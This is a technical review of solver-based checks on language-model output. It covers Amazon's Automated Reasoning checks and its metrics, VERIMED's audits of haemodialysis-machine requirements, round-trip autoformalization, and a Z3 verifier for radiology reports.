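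Requiring all three redundant translations to agree cut the number of wrong answers approved from 27 to 10, but it also cut the number of right answers approved from 317 to 169, so precision rose by only about two points. The paper doesn't break down the remaining 10 errors, which could come from misreadings that all three models shared, faulty rules or wrong labels in the test set.

### What measured soundness measures

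The paper borrows the word "soundness" from logic but uses it for a rate:

measured soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

For ARc, this is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. The denominator includes every answer that ARc refused to approve, so each refusal raises the score or leaves it unchanged. A guardrail that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the metric rewards abstention and therefore report recall alongside it.

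They defend the metric by saying that their customers run chatbots with thousands of interactions a day and want to know how likely a given request is to end in a wrong approval. This is a reasonable question for an operator, but the answer depends heavily on how often the chatbot errs. If a chatbot were right 99% of the time, a guardrail that approved everything would have a measured soundness of 99%.

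Someone reading an approved answer needs to know the checker's precision, the share of its approvals that are correct. In this test, 10 of ARc's 179 approvals were wrong (about 1 in 18), compared with 49 of 671 (about 1 in 14) for Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking. The solver and the judge differ little in precision, but the judge approved more than three times as many correct answers.

Precision also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. In the test that share is a third, which lowers ARc's precision. If only 5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, and ARc approved right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the test, it would approve about 1,420 right answers and 9 wrong ones out of 10,000. About 1 approval in 160 would then be wrong. The judges' precision would also be higher with fewer wrong answers.

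The judges' precision has also been getting closer to ARc's. In a test by Bayless and colleagues on a slightly smaller version of the test set, Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking reached a precision of 88.2%, compared with 92.6% for ARc. With Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank from 4.4 points to 1.7. Newer models may narrow it further, although they should also improve ARc's translations.

In a smaller experiment on the earlier test set, the team gave three language-model judges the rules from the Policy Model Creator instead of the original document. The judges' wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18, and their precision rose to 93.5% with a recall of 24.7%. On the same items, ARc had 13 wrong approvals, with a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 15.6%. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from writing the policy out as explicit rules, whether a solver or a language model applies them, but the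 differences are too small to establish how much the solver itself contributes.

### The figure of 99% in Amazon's announcements

AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026).

In the paper's test, ARc recognised 15 out of 100 correct answers, whereas most readers would take the advertised figure to mean that it recognises 99. It correctly classified 42.4% of all items as valid or not valid, a lower overall accuracy than that of any language-model judge in the table. Its measured soundness is the result that comes close to the advertised figure.

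*Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), a blog post for startups, states more specifically that when ARc marked an answer as Valid on ConditionalQA, the flag was correct in over 99% of cases. This conflicts with the paper the post cites for the method, which reports a precision of 94.4%. No configuration of ARc reaches 99% precision on this dataset in either version of the paper. Stefano Buliani is an author of both the paper and the post, so the most likely explanation is a mix-up in the post between precision and measured soundness.

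The same post estimates that checking 100,000 answers would cost $80,000 with human reviewers, who check 50 answers an hour at $40 an hour, and $13.60 with ARc. This assumes that ARc replaces the reviewers. In the test, ARc approved only 179 of 1,689 answers. At that rate, a company that sent the rest of its 100,000 answers to reviewers would still pay them about $71,500. An and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that low recall leads to more deferrals, not more failures, and that a chatbot can often revise a rejected answer without human help.

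### Doubts about the labels

All these percentages are accurate only if the test set's labels are right. People annotated the original ConditionalQA answers, but the paper reports no audit of those labels or of the altered answers. Mechanical changes can easily produce wrong labels. For example, if the question says the person is over 65, deleting "if you are over 65" from the answer leaves it correct, yet the test would count an approval as an error.

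Label errors have distorted results on similar datasets. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examines two benchmarks for translating English into logic and finds significant errors in their reference translations. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of three language models by 11 to 23 percentage points. This is not direct evidence about ConditionalQA, but it shows how much an audit can change measured accuracy.

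ARc made only ten wrong approvals, so a few bad labels would change its precision noticeably. Precision would reach the claimed 99% only if at least nine of the ten were labelling errors, which is unlikely. Any mislabelled items among the 169 right approvals would lower the figure.

Running each item three times also makes the sample look larger than it is. The ten wrong approvals may come from as few as four different answers. ARc wrongly approved an average of about three of the 563 items per run, and the sample is too small to say with confidence that its true soundness on this measure is above 99%.

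An and colleagues also caution that their altered answers may not resemble the errors language models make in practice. A chatbot is more likely to misread a threshold or overlook an exception than to merge two contradictory conditions. They leave testing on naturally occurring errors to future work.

### Revising rejected answers

ARc returns the relevant rules or a pair of scenarios, which a language model can use to correct its answer. In the park example, the model could add "unless you buy 15 credits". An and colleagues tested this on human-vetted policies from six businesses. After three rounds of revision, the share of answers that ARc judged Valid rose from 9% to 46%.

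Within five rounds, 83% of answers initially found Invalid and 69% of those found Satisfiable became Valid, compared with 25% of the ambiguous ones and none of the Impossible ones. The lower rates make sense, because an Impossible or ambiguous finding often results from a defect in the policy model, which rewriting the answer can't fix.

The experiment's obvious weakness is that ARc judged its own success. A second experiment, on an earlier test set of 522 items, also used other judges. Each method gave feedback for up to ten rounds, and Sonnet 3.7 revised the answers. The number of answers ARc approved rose from 55 to 123. A single Sonnet 3.7 judge approved almost all the answers after one round.

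When a panel of three language-model judges assessed ARc's final answers, ARc had a measured soundness of 89.9%. By the paper's definition, this implies that the panel rejected about 53 of the 123 answers ARc had approved. The panel may well have been wrong about many of them, but the result means that the 99.4% from the main experiment doesn't carry over to a system that revises answers until they pass, because each round gives a wrong answer another chance to be approved.

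The clearest evidence in ARc's favour comes from the 14 questions that the documents can't answer, where any approval is an error. After ten rounds, ARc had approved one answer, the panel nine, and the single Sonnet 3.7 judge all 14. A checker that requires a derivation from the rules seems to resist this kind of pressure much better, although the sample is small.

### What human vetting adds

The Ryanair case study measured the effect of vetting on 62 test answers, 44 of them correct. With the automatically extracted rules, ARc approved 11 correct answers and 2 wrong ones. After several hours of work on the rules, it approved 20 correct answers and no wrong ones, so recall rose from 25% to 45.5%.

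This is encouraging, but it concerns a single policy, and the people revising the rules had access to all but about a third of the tests. Twenty approvals without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

Much of the work was interpreting the policy. It offers a refund if a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify. It also addresses a death before the day of travel but not one on the day itself. The airline has to settle such questions, and the rules then record its decisions for every later answer.

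### Healthcare uses and documented limits

AWS regularly names healthcare as an intended market. *Build reliable AI systems with Automated Reasoning on Amazon Bedrock* (2025), a technical article from AWS, demonstrates the service on a system that assesses patients' risk of hospital readmission. HKU SPACE AI Hub's repost of the article also mentions pharmaceutical companies, which could check that marketing claims rest on FDA-approved evidence. Buliani and colleagues suggest clinical protocols and procedures for handling patient data as source documents. These are demonstrations and proposals, and the paper doesn't test ARc on a clinical guideline, so its error rate on such guidelines is unknown.

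*What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, part of the AWS documentation, describes the service's limits. The most important for medicine is that a Valid finding covers only what the policy's variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who writes that they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, ARc may declare the statement valid.

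A medical answer could fail in the same way. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient, "With an eGFR of 45 you can take metformin, and you can stop your insulin." A policy that covers only metformin might support the first claim but have no variable for insulin. ARc can return a NoTranslations finding for the part it didn't check, so the surrounding software must examine every finding instead of stopping at the first Valid one.

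ARc also only reports its findings, so the customer's application determines whether to show the answer, revise it or pass it to a person. The service supports only US English and can't check an answer while the model is still writing it. It doesn't protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. Rules with non-linear arithmetic may time out, which could affect formulas such as body mass index. According to An and colleagues, the three translations add an average of 5 to 15 seconds per answer. That delay is tolerable for a letter but slow for a conversation.

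AWS has built separate tools for AI agents, and these do block actions. It released the latest, Greenlight, as a preview in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how Greenlight compares each tool call with approved rules and stops calls that violate them. Because tool calls are structured data, Greenlight avoids most of the translation that limits ARc. A person must still write or review the rules. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* also reports AWS's caveat that a proof holds only for the policies and system the customer has specified and modelled.

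There appears to be no independent evaluation of ARc. Outsiders can't repeat the main experiment because AWS has not released ConditionalQA-logic, but the service is open to any customer. A hospital could therefore run its own test with a vetted policy and real chatbot answers that clinicians have labelled, and count how many approved answers are wrong.

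## Translating medical-device requirements into logic

Amazon's service translates each chatbot answer several times but the policy document only once, so a mistake in the policy translation affects every answer. Medical-device makers have the same problem with safety requirements, which engineers write in ordinary English and which govern machines attached to patients.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents VERIMED, a system in which a language model translates requirements into formulas and the solver Z3 looks for faults in the result. The main test case is a haemodialysis machine, which pumps a patient's blood through a filter while a fluid called dialysate flows along the other side of the filter's membrane and carries waste away. The machine must control the dialysate's temperature and composition, monitor pressures and detect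 air in the blood line. Its 64 requirements come from a published case study that other researchers had already formalised by hand in several notations.

### One model for all the requirements

Most of the requirements have the form "if P, then Q". For example, the alarm must sound if a bolus (a quantity of fluid given at once) is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 mL. In SMT-LIB this becomes:

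```
(=> (and bolus_active (> volume 400.0)) alarm_active)
```

The other requirements are invariants, which must hold in every state, such as a permitted range for the dialysate temperature. VERIMED encodes these as plain conditions without a trigger. It then joins all the formulas into one model:

M = C ∧ ρ₁ ∧ ρ₂ ∧ … ∧ ρ₆₄

Each ρ is the formula for one requirement, and C contains background facts, for example that flow rates are never negative.

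To work together, the formulas must use the same name for the same quantity. If one formula used "volume" and another "infused_ml", the solver would treat them as unrelated variables. Hall and Eiers therefore fixed a schema of 85 typed variables, with Booleans for machine states and real numbers for measurements, and included it in every prompt. The schema also limits what the formulas can express. If it has only one variable for conductivity, no formula can distinguish the value an operator sets from the value a sensor measures.

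VERIMED's model describes a single moment. A requirement that the blood pump stops and remains stopped becomes a condition on the current state, so the model doesn't capture that the pump must stay stopped. Hall and Eiers list this as a limitation. The unrolled formulas used in bounded model checking could express such requirements, but VERIMED doesn't use them.

### Four audits

VERIMED runs four audits on the model. In the table, pᵢ is the trigger of requirement i, qᵢ is the required response, and M₋ᵢ is the model without requirement i. In all four audits, an "unsat" result signals a possible defect.

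| Audit | Query | Meaning of "unsat" |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | M | The requirements contradict one another |
| Vacuousness | C ∧ pᵢ | The trigger can never occur |
| Violatability | C ∧ pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ | The background facts already rule out a breach |
| Redundancy | M₋ᵢ ∧ pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ | The other requirements already enforce this one |

For the bolus requirement, the violatability query checks for a state with an active bolus, more than 400 mL infused and no alarm. Such a state should exist, because otherwise the requirement would add nothing to the background facts. For an invariant, the query uses ¬ρᵢ instead of pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ, and the vacuousness audit doesn't apply.

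Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a valid model of all 64 requirements on its first attempt. The model was consistent, none of its 39 conditional requirements was vacuous, and every requirement could be violated. The audits flagged two requirements as redundant.

One of the requirements flagged as redundant puts the machine into bypass mode, which keeps dialysate away from the dialyser, when the dialysate's conductivity leaves the permitted range. Another requirement says that conductivity must be between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm. In the model, this always holds, so the bypass is never needed. Deleting the bypass requirement would nevertheless remove the protection against conductivity leaving that range. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a prompt for review. The other flagged requirement, an alarm for low venous pressure, is redundant for the same reason, because a separate requirement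 keeps the pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above its lower limit.

Both cases come from ambiguous wording. The conductivity requirement says "must be" and the pressure requirement says "is always", and either phrase can describe what the machine should achieve or what is true in every state. The encoding represents both meanings the same way. The temperature requirement is worded like the conductivity requirement, yet the audits did not flag the temperature alarms. The schema probably has separate variables for the set and measured temperatures.

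Passing the consistency audit means little for conditional requirements, because any state in which no trigger occurs satisfies them all. For example, the invented requirements "if dialysate is below 33 °C, sound the alarm" and "if dialysate is below 33 °C, silence the alarm" are consistent because both hold when the dialysate is at 33 °C or above. Each trigger is possible, each requirement can be violated, and neither implies the other, so the pair passes all four audits. Checking whether each trigger can occur with every requirement in force (M ∧ pᵢ) would expose the conflict and also flag the bypass requirement.

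### Planted faults

An experiment with deliberate faults showed the same weakness. Hall and Eiers wrote a faulty version of each requirement, with a changed threshold, a weakened trigger or a wrong response, and substituted these one at a time. All 64 altered sets remained consistent, including one that reversed the required response to dialysate below 33 °C, which is to disconnect the dialyser and sound an alarm.

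VERIMED still detected 63 of the 64 faults by comparing each altered formula with the original and finding a state where they differ. In a larger test, the same comparison detected 249 of 256 altered requirements (97.3%). The faults in that test followed four patterns from haemodialysis incident reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration.

These detection rates depend on having a correct formula to compare against. The method suits an engineer who edits an approved document and wants to see every way the edit changes behaviour, but it can't find an error in the first draft. High rates are also unsurprising, because the solver compares formulas exactly and misses a fault only if the two are equivalent. This happened with one requirement, where the schema could not express the difference between the faulty version and the original.

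### Readings that differ at 33 and 40 degrees

When no trusted formula exists, VERIMED looks for disagreement between translations. The language model translates the same requirement five times, at a setting that makes its output vary. Two translations ρᵃ and ρᵇ agree if both of these formulas are unsatisfiable:

C ∧ ρᵃ ∧ ¬ρᵇ  
C ∧ ρᵇ ∧ ¬ρᵃ

If either is satisfiable, the solver returns a state that one translation permits and the other forbids.

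The requirement that dialysate temperature must be "within 33 to 40 °C" shows how this works. The samples contained three readings:

| Reading | Exactly 33 °C | Exactly 40 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 33 < T < 40 | forbidden | forbidden |
| 33 ≤ T ≤ 40 | permitted | permitted |
| 33 < T ≤ 40 | forbidden | permitted |

To compare the first two, the solver looks for a temperature that satisfies 33 ≤ T ≤ 40 but not 33 < T < 40. Only 33 and 40 qualify. It finds no temperature that satisfies the second but not the first, because the inclusive range contains every temperature in the exclusive one. Tests at 32, 36 and 41 °C would not have revealed the difference.

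VERIMED gives these temperatures to the language model, which rewrites the requirement, and the process repeats until all the samples agree. The final text requires a temperature setting from 33 to 40 °C "inclusive". An engineer then reviews it.

VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements as ambiguous, and none after up to five rounds of rewriting. The size of each disagreement is uncertain, because the published counts list 14 different encodings for one requirement and six for each of two others, while the described method uses five samples, which can yield at most five encodings.

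Some of the flagged requirements did have a flaw. For example, one sets an air limit of 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next sets 0.3 mL for flows of "200 to 400 mL/min", so both limits seem to apply at exactly 200 mL/min. The consistency audit can't detect this overlap because the model is satisfiable at any other flow. The rewritten text assigns 200 mL/min to the lower range, which has the stricter limit.

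Others look like noise from the translator. For one requirement, the rewriting changed little more than "put the machine in bypass" to "activate bypass mode". The original was probably clear enough to an engineer, and the new wording may be easier for the model to match to a variable.

The rewriting can also change what a requirement means. The original text on anticoagulant, which stops blood from clotting in the machine, tells the pump to deliver it at the set rate or set volume. The rewritten version drops the set volume and adds conditions about the patient being connected and delivery being active. VERIMED counted the ambiguity as resolved because all the samples then agreed, but their agreement shows only that the language model now translates the text in one way. In the temperature example, the rewriting also changed "parameter" to "setting", which the disagreement at 33 and 40 °C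 did not justify.

### Counterexamples as feedback

The solver's concrete states can also be used to correct answers about the machine. With help from a language model, Hall and Eiers wrote 65 questions that each describe a situation and ask what the machine must do. For example, if the dialysate reaches 43 °C during initiation, the machine must disconnect the dialyser from the dialysate, activate bypass mode and sound an alarm. In 21 of the questions, no action is mandatory.

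For a scenario s and an answer a, the solver checks

M ∧ s ∧ ¬a

"Unsat" means the answer follows from the requirements. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample, a state that fits the scenario and the requirements but contradicts the answer. The language model had one initial attempt and up to five more, with different feedback in each condition:

| Feedback after a rejected answer | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted in the end |
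|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 55.4% |
| A notice that the answer was rejected | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| The violated requirements | 46.2% | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 46.2% | 98.5% |

Extra attempts alone barely helped, so the content of the feedback mattered. Naming the requirements helped considerably, and adding a counterexample left only one answer unaccepted. This may be partly because the counterexample reveals much of the solution. The repair prompt lists the counterexample's values and where they conflict with the model's answer, so a model that omitted bypass mode can copy it from a counterexample in which it is active.

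The verifier that gave the feedback also scored the answers, and any answer it accepted counted as correct. The 98.5% therefore measures agreement with the formulas. If a formula contained a mistake, the feedback would lead the model towards the same mistake, and the verifier would then mark the answer as correct. The questions had reference answers, so people could have scored the final answers independently.

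Another weakness of the query is that the verifier would accept any answer when a scenario contradicts the requirements. For example, a scenario with a conductivity of 17 mS/cm makes M ∧ s unsatisfiable, because conductivity is required to stay between 12.5 and 16.0. VERIMED needs to test for contradictory premises before running its query, as Amazon's service does.

### Round trips

All these results depend on whether M has the same meaning as the source text. To test this, Hall and Eiers translated each formula back into English, translated that English into a new formula, and used the solver to compare the two formulas. They matched for all 64 haemodialysis requirements.

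They repeated the test on 144 requirements for an infusion pump that patients use to give themselves pain relief. At first, 135 passed (93.75%), and the other nine passed after one repair. The mismatches included swapped alarm codes, missing "else" branches and constraints omitted from tables. The pump was the only other device tested, and both devices are infusion machines, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of device.

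Hall and Eiers took the method from *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), which applied it to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. In the first pass, only 45% to 67% of the rules passed the round-trip check, depending on the model and the field of law. Statutes are harder to translate than device requirements because they contain nested exceptions and refer to one another, and the vocabulary for these rules had nearly 200 predicates.

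When the two formulas differ, a language model decides which of the three translations first lost the meaning and repairs only that one. With Claude Opus 4.6 in every role, this raised the share of matching formulas from 45% to 85% for traffic and from 62% to 86% for wildlife. With GPT-5.2 in every role, this method worked less well than starting again, because GPT-5.2 nearly always picked the first translation as the faulty one. Having Claude diagnose the errors while GPT-5.2 did everything else raised the share to 91% for traffic and 95% for wildlife, the best results in the study.

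These gains overstate how much the formulas improved, because only a repair to the first translation changes the formula an engineer would use. In the traffic experiment, about three-quarters of Claude's diagnoses located the error in the back-translation or the second formalisation. Repairing those steps makes the round trip succeed but leaves the original formula unchanged.

A round trip can also preserve an error. Suppose the first translation of the bolus requirement drops the condition that a bolus is active. The back-translation then reads "if the infused volume exceeds 400 mL, the alarm must sound". The next translation turns this into the same faulty formula, and the solver confirms that the two are equivalent. The second translation doesn't use the source text, so it can't reveal the missing condition. Amrollahi and colleagues describe this limitation. VERIMED also uses the same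 model and schema throughout, which makes it likely that an unusual phrase will be misinterpreted the same way in both translations into logic.

To estimate how informative the round-trip check is, Amrollahi and others used a separate language model to compare each rule with its back-translation. The model labelled the two unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often when the rule failed the check as when it passed. It also gave one of these labels to about 16% of the rules that passed, although it is unreliable on legal text.

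One of the researchers also read 25 rules with their formulas, without knowing the solver's verdict. Of the 14 that had passed, one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, three had minor errors and eight were faithful, so most failures in this small sample came from the translation back. A failed round trip is therefore a reason to check a formula, but weak evidence that the formula is wrong.

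### Errors that leave the verdict unchanged

A wrong formula can also return the expected verdict, so running it won't always reveal the error. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where reversing a single inequality leaves the verdict at "sat" (satisfiable). The formulas "x > 5" and "x < 5" are each satisfiable because some numbers are greater than 5 and others are less, although no number satisfies both.

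To find such errors, they trained a language model with 27 billion parameters to judge whether a candidate formula is right for a given problem. The training labels came from Z3, which checked whether each candidate and a reference formula implied each other. Once trained, the verifier can judge formulas for new problems without a reference.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct formula scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On 950 formulas that language models had written, 260 of them wrong despite the right verdict, the verifier scored 0.961. A vote among five samples scored 0.863, and the solver's verdict alone scored 0.500 because right and wrong formulas shared a verdict. On another set of 488 formulas, a round-trip check scored 0.578, compared with 0.950 for the trained approach. About a third of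 the problems in the main test had also appeared in the training data, but leaving them out lowered the verifier's score only to 0.955.

High agreement with a reference does not guarantee agreement with what a person meant. Singh and colleagues compared their verifier with an ordinary language-model judge on a set of contested cases. The verifier was much better at predicting equivalence to the reference formula (0.907 against 0.654), but the judge was better at predicting how a panel of language models interpreted the text (0.778 against 0.679). The verifier had apparently learned the reference writers' conventions, which can differ from a natural reading of the text. However, a panel of models is only a rough substitute for the people who wrote the problems.

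### When translation costs more than it gains

Translation errors can outweigh the benefit of exact reasoning. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on questions from four reasoning datasets, once answering directly and once writing SMT-LIB for Z3 to solve. With Z3, Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite improved from 40.6% to 75.4% on ProofWriter, whose problems spell out all their facts and rules. On FOLIO, whose passages use more natural English, o3-mini fell from 94.5% to 50.0%.

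The paper's abstract says this loss occurs on "factual" tasks, but FOLIO tests logical reasoning, so translation doesn't always help on logical tasks. The effect also depends on the model. On ProofWriter, where Gemini gained so much, DeepSeek R1 dropped from 94.2% to 49.4%. All five models are from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably translate better. A solver helps most when the model reasons poorly and the text is already close to logic, as many device requirements are.

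Ganguly and colleagues also tested whether variation in the formulas could help detect wrong answers. They sampled several SMT-LIB programs for each question, counted how often each grammatical construction appeared, and used entropy to measure how widely the choice of constructions varied. Answers with higher entropy were more likely to be wrong. For o3-mini on ProofWriter, entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.93. However, the test used 100 questions, and o3-mini answered about 94% of the full dataset correctly, so the result probably depends on only a few errors. For Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite on the same dataset, the AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance.

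Combining several such signals and withholding the most doubtful answers reduced error rates by 14% to 100%, depending on the task and model. VERIMED's test for disagreement has an advantage here because, like Amazon's, it compares what the formulas mean rather than how they are written.

### Errors that several samples share

A vote among samples fails when the most common reading is wrong. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. The task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. Of 30 formalisations, eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position exists, and only five were correct, so voting produced the wrong formalisation.

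Their remedy is to make the model express the same task in two formal languages. An algorithm builds both languages from fragments of sampled formulas, but cuts the formulas in different places for each. One language might treat "if the bolus is active, then …" as a single block, while the other has separate blocks for "if … then …" and "the bolus is active". Both languages can express all the sampled formulas, but never with the same structure, so the model can't repeat the same pattern in both. The system accepts a formula only if the solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

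Dai and others counted a formula as correct if it held for the right outputs of a program and failed on the outputs of every faulty version in the test. Compared with the best alternative, their method raised the share of accepted formulas that were correct by a relative 12.0% on an easier benchmark and 42.9% on a harder one. Between 44% and 81% of the formulas it accepted were correct, depending on the model, benchmark and strictness of the test.

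The method achieves this partly by accepting formulas less often. It accepted at least one formula for 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. Shared errors also became less common. When both formulas in a pair were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 21.9% of the time on the easier benchmark, down from 25.2% for pairs within a single language. On the harder benchmark, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

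One of their cases shows how VERIMED's ambiguity test could miss an ambiguous requirement. A task asks whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word, but doesn't say what the answer should be if the first word is empty. All ten formulas in one language gave "true" for an empty word, while eight of the ten in the other gave "false". Someone who had sampled only the first language would have seen complete agreement and concluded that the text was clear. Similarly, some of the 52 haemodialysis requirements that VERIMED did not flag may have several reasonable readings, of which the model consistently picks one.

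### Why no solver can check the intention

Dai and colleagues explain why none of these methods can settle the question completely. A formula defines a set, the combinations of values that make it true. The writer's intention also defines a set, the combinations they want to permit. A translation is correct if the two sets are the same. A solver can compare two formulas, but it can't compare a formula with the intended set, which only the writer knows. Expressing the intention as a formula would require another translation, which could be wrong in the same ways.

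Round trips, votes and trained verifiers therefore compare a formula with a substitute for the intended meaning, such as a second formula, a reference or another model's reading. Any of these can contain the same mistake as the formula. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that their checks don't measure faithfulness directly and advise against using the results in safety-critical work without independent expert review. Amrollahi and colleagues give the same warning and specifically mention medical devices.

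An engineer who can't read SMT-LIB can still say whether dialysate at exactly 33 °C is acceptable, and the solver is good at finding cases where two readings of a requirement differ. VERIMED has a language model choose the new wording before an engineer reviews it. It could instead have the engineer judge those cases first, which would make it harder to overlook a lost option such as the anticoagulant volume.

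The engineer may not be able to answer, because whoever wrote the requirement may never have considered the exact endpoint. Someone responsible for the device then has to decide. The solver also flags a requirement only when at least two translations differ, so this check misses any misreading that all of them share.

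## Checking whether an AI radiology report follows from its own findings

A radiology report usually has two main parts. The Findings describe what is visible in the image, and the Impression gives the diagnoses the radiologist draws from it. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can draft both parts, but the parts don't always agree. A draft may describe fluid around a lung and then conclude that the chest is normal.

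Software can catch this kind of error without the image, because the report contains both the evidence and the conclusion. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University built such a check around Z3 in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, a preprint released in February 2026 and revised in October. Some of them also worked on the trained formula verifier in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*.

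### The query and its four outcomes

After the vision-language model has written a report, a second model translates the Findings into predicates, statements that are either true or false. A knowledge base, which clinicians audited, contains rules that connect findings to diagnoses. For each diagnosis d, the verifier tests whether

Φ ∧ K ⊨ d

where Φ stands for the translated Findings and K for the knowledge base. Z3 does this by adding ¬d and checking for an "unsat" result.

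Take pleural effusion, which is fluid in the space around a lung. When a patient stands, the fluid collects at the costophrenic angle, the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs, and blunts it. Here is an invented and simplified rule, with b for "blunted angle" and e for "effusion": b → e. If the Findings describe a blunted angle, the query is

b ∧ (b → e) ∧ ¬e

This has no solution, so the effusion follows from the Findings. If the Findings describe sharp angles, b is false and Z3 finds a solution in which e is also false, so the effusion doesn't follow. The verifier then compares the result with the Impression:

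| Findings | Impression states an effusion | Impression doesn't state one |
|---|---|---|
| Blunted angle, so an effusion follows | Supported | Missed |
| Sharp angles, so it doesn't follow | Unsupported | Correctly excluded |

An unsupported diagnosis may contradict the Findings or merely go beyond them. Amazon's service labels the first case Invalid and the second Satisfiable, but the four outcomes here don't distinguish between them.

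The invented rule is too strong, because thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lung, can also blunt the angle. A better rule is b → (e ∨ t), where t stands for "thickening". The query then has a solution in which t is true and e is false, so the Impression of an effusion is no longer supported. A radiologist would write "small effusion or pleural thickening" instead. Whether a diagnosis counts as supported therefore depends on how strongly the knowledge base links it to its signs, which is a medical judgement.

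### Unmentioned findings

The verifier makes a closed-world assumption, meaning it treats any finding the report doesn't mention as absent. Singh and colleagues argue that this matches how clinicians document images. That is partly fair, since radiologists don't list every abnormality they have ruled out. But a model may also omit a finding it failed to detect, and the verifier treats both kinds of omission the same way.

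The assumption can create support for a diagnosis as well as remove it. Suppose the verifier uses the better rule, treats thickening as a finding, and receives a report that mentions only a blunted angle. Because the report doesn't mention thickening, the verifier adds ¬t. That leaves an effusion as the only explanation, so e follows. Conversely, if a model correctly diagnoses an effusion but doesn't describe the angle, the verifier treats the angle as sharp and the diagnosis as unsupported.

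Unmentioned findings could instead be left open, as with the missing eGFR in the metformin example, but more diagnoses would then remain undecided. Systems that decide trial eligibility have their own ways of handling missing data.

The closed-world assumption also leaves the solver little to compute, since it gives every finding a truth value. Singh and others report that Z3 answers these queries in milliseconds, fast enough for a hospital's imaging system.

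### Results for seven models

The group tested seven vision-language models on five chest X-ray datasets. The verifier doesn't need a radiologist's report for comparison, unlike common text metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE-L. Those metrics count overlapping words, so they penalise harmless paraphrases and can miss a contradiction between the Findings and the Impression.

Google's medical model MedGemma-27B had a reported soundness of 0.981 and a completeness of 0.972. The general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B had a soundness of at least 0.99 but a completeness of about 0.87. LLaVA-Vicuna-7B was more prone to unsupported diagnoses, with a soundness of about 0.95.

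These numbers look excellent, but they don't match the definitions in the preprint. By those definitions, soundness is the share of stated diagnoses that follow from the Findings, and completeness is the share of diagnoses following from the Findings that the Impression states. The published values instead fit these formulas:

measured soundness = 1 − (unsupported diagnoses ÷ all pairs)  
measured completeness = 1 − (missed diagnoses ÷ all pairs)

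Each pair is one report and one diagnosis that the verifier tests. Amazon's measured soundness has the same form. Most reports don't involve most diagnoses, so correct exclusions make up most of the denominator and every model scores close to 1. The ratios described in the definitions do appear in the results, as precision and recall.

From these figures one can work back to approximate counts per 1,000 pairs:

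| | MedGemma-27B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 69 | 97 |
| Unsupported | 19 | 6 |
| Missed | 28 | 130 |
| Correctly excluded | 884 | 767 |
| Stated diagnoses that follow from the Findings | 78.5% | 94.4% |
| Diagnoses following from the Findings that the model states | 71.1% | 42.8% |

Qwen3-VL-8B's reports rarely include a diagnosis that their Findings sections don't support, but they omit more than half of the diagnoses those sections imply. MedGemma-27B's reports omit fewer, but more than a fifth of the diagnoses they include lack support. Singh and colleagues call MedGemma-27B balanced and conclude that scaling within the medical domain improves coherence. The comparison can't establish this, because the two models differ in size and general design as well as in medical training.

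As with Amazon's metric, a model can score higher by abstaining. If MedGemma-27B had written the same Findings but left the Impression empty, its measured soundness would have been 1 and its measured completeness about 0.90, both higher than Qwen3-VL-8B's.

Some of the errors in the table may be the verifier's own mistakes. If the second model drops a finding during translation, or the knowledge base lacks a rule, the verifier marks a sensible diagnosis as unsupported. The group states that its guarantee depends on accurate perception of the image and faithful translation of the text. Checking whether the Impression follows from the Findings depends on the translation, but an Impression that passes this check can still be wrong about the patient if the model misread the image. The revised preprint includes a conference checklist whose questions about limitations and statistical significance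 are still unanswered.

### Deleting unsupported diagnoses

The verifier can also filter a report by deleting every stated diagnosis that doesn't follow from the Findings. Singh and colleagues tested this on CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, two datasets with diagnostic labels for each image. Filtering raised measured soundness and precision on both, and slightly lowered recall and completeness. Their abstract describes the filter as "a rigorous post-hoc guarantee" that works by "systematically eliminating unsupported hallucinations".

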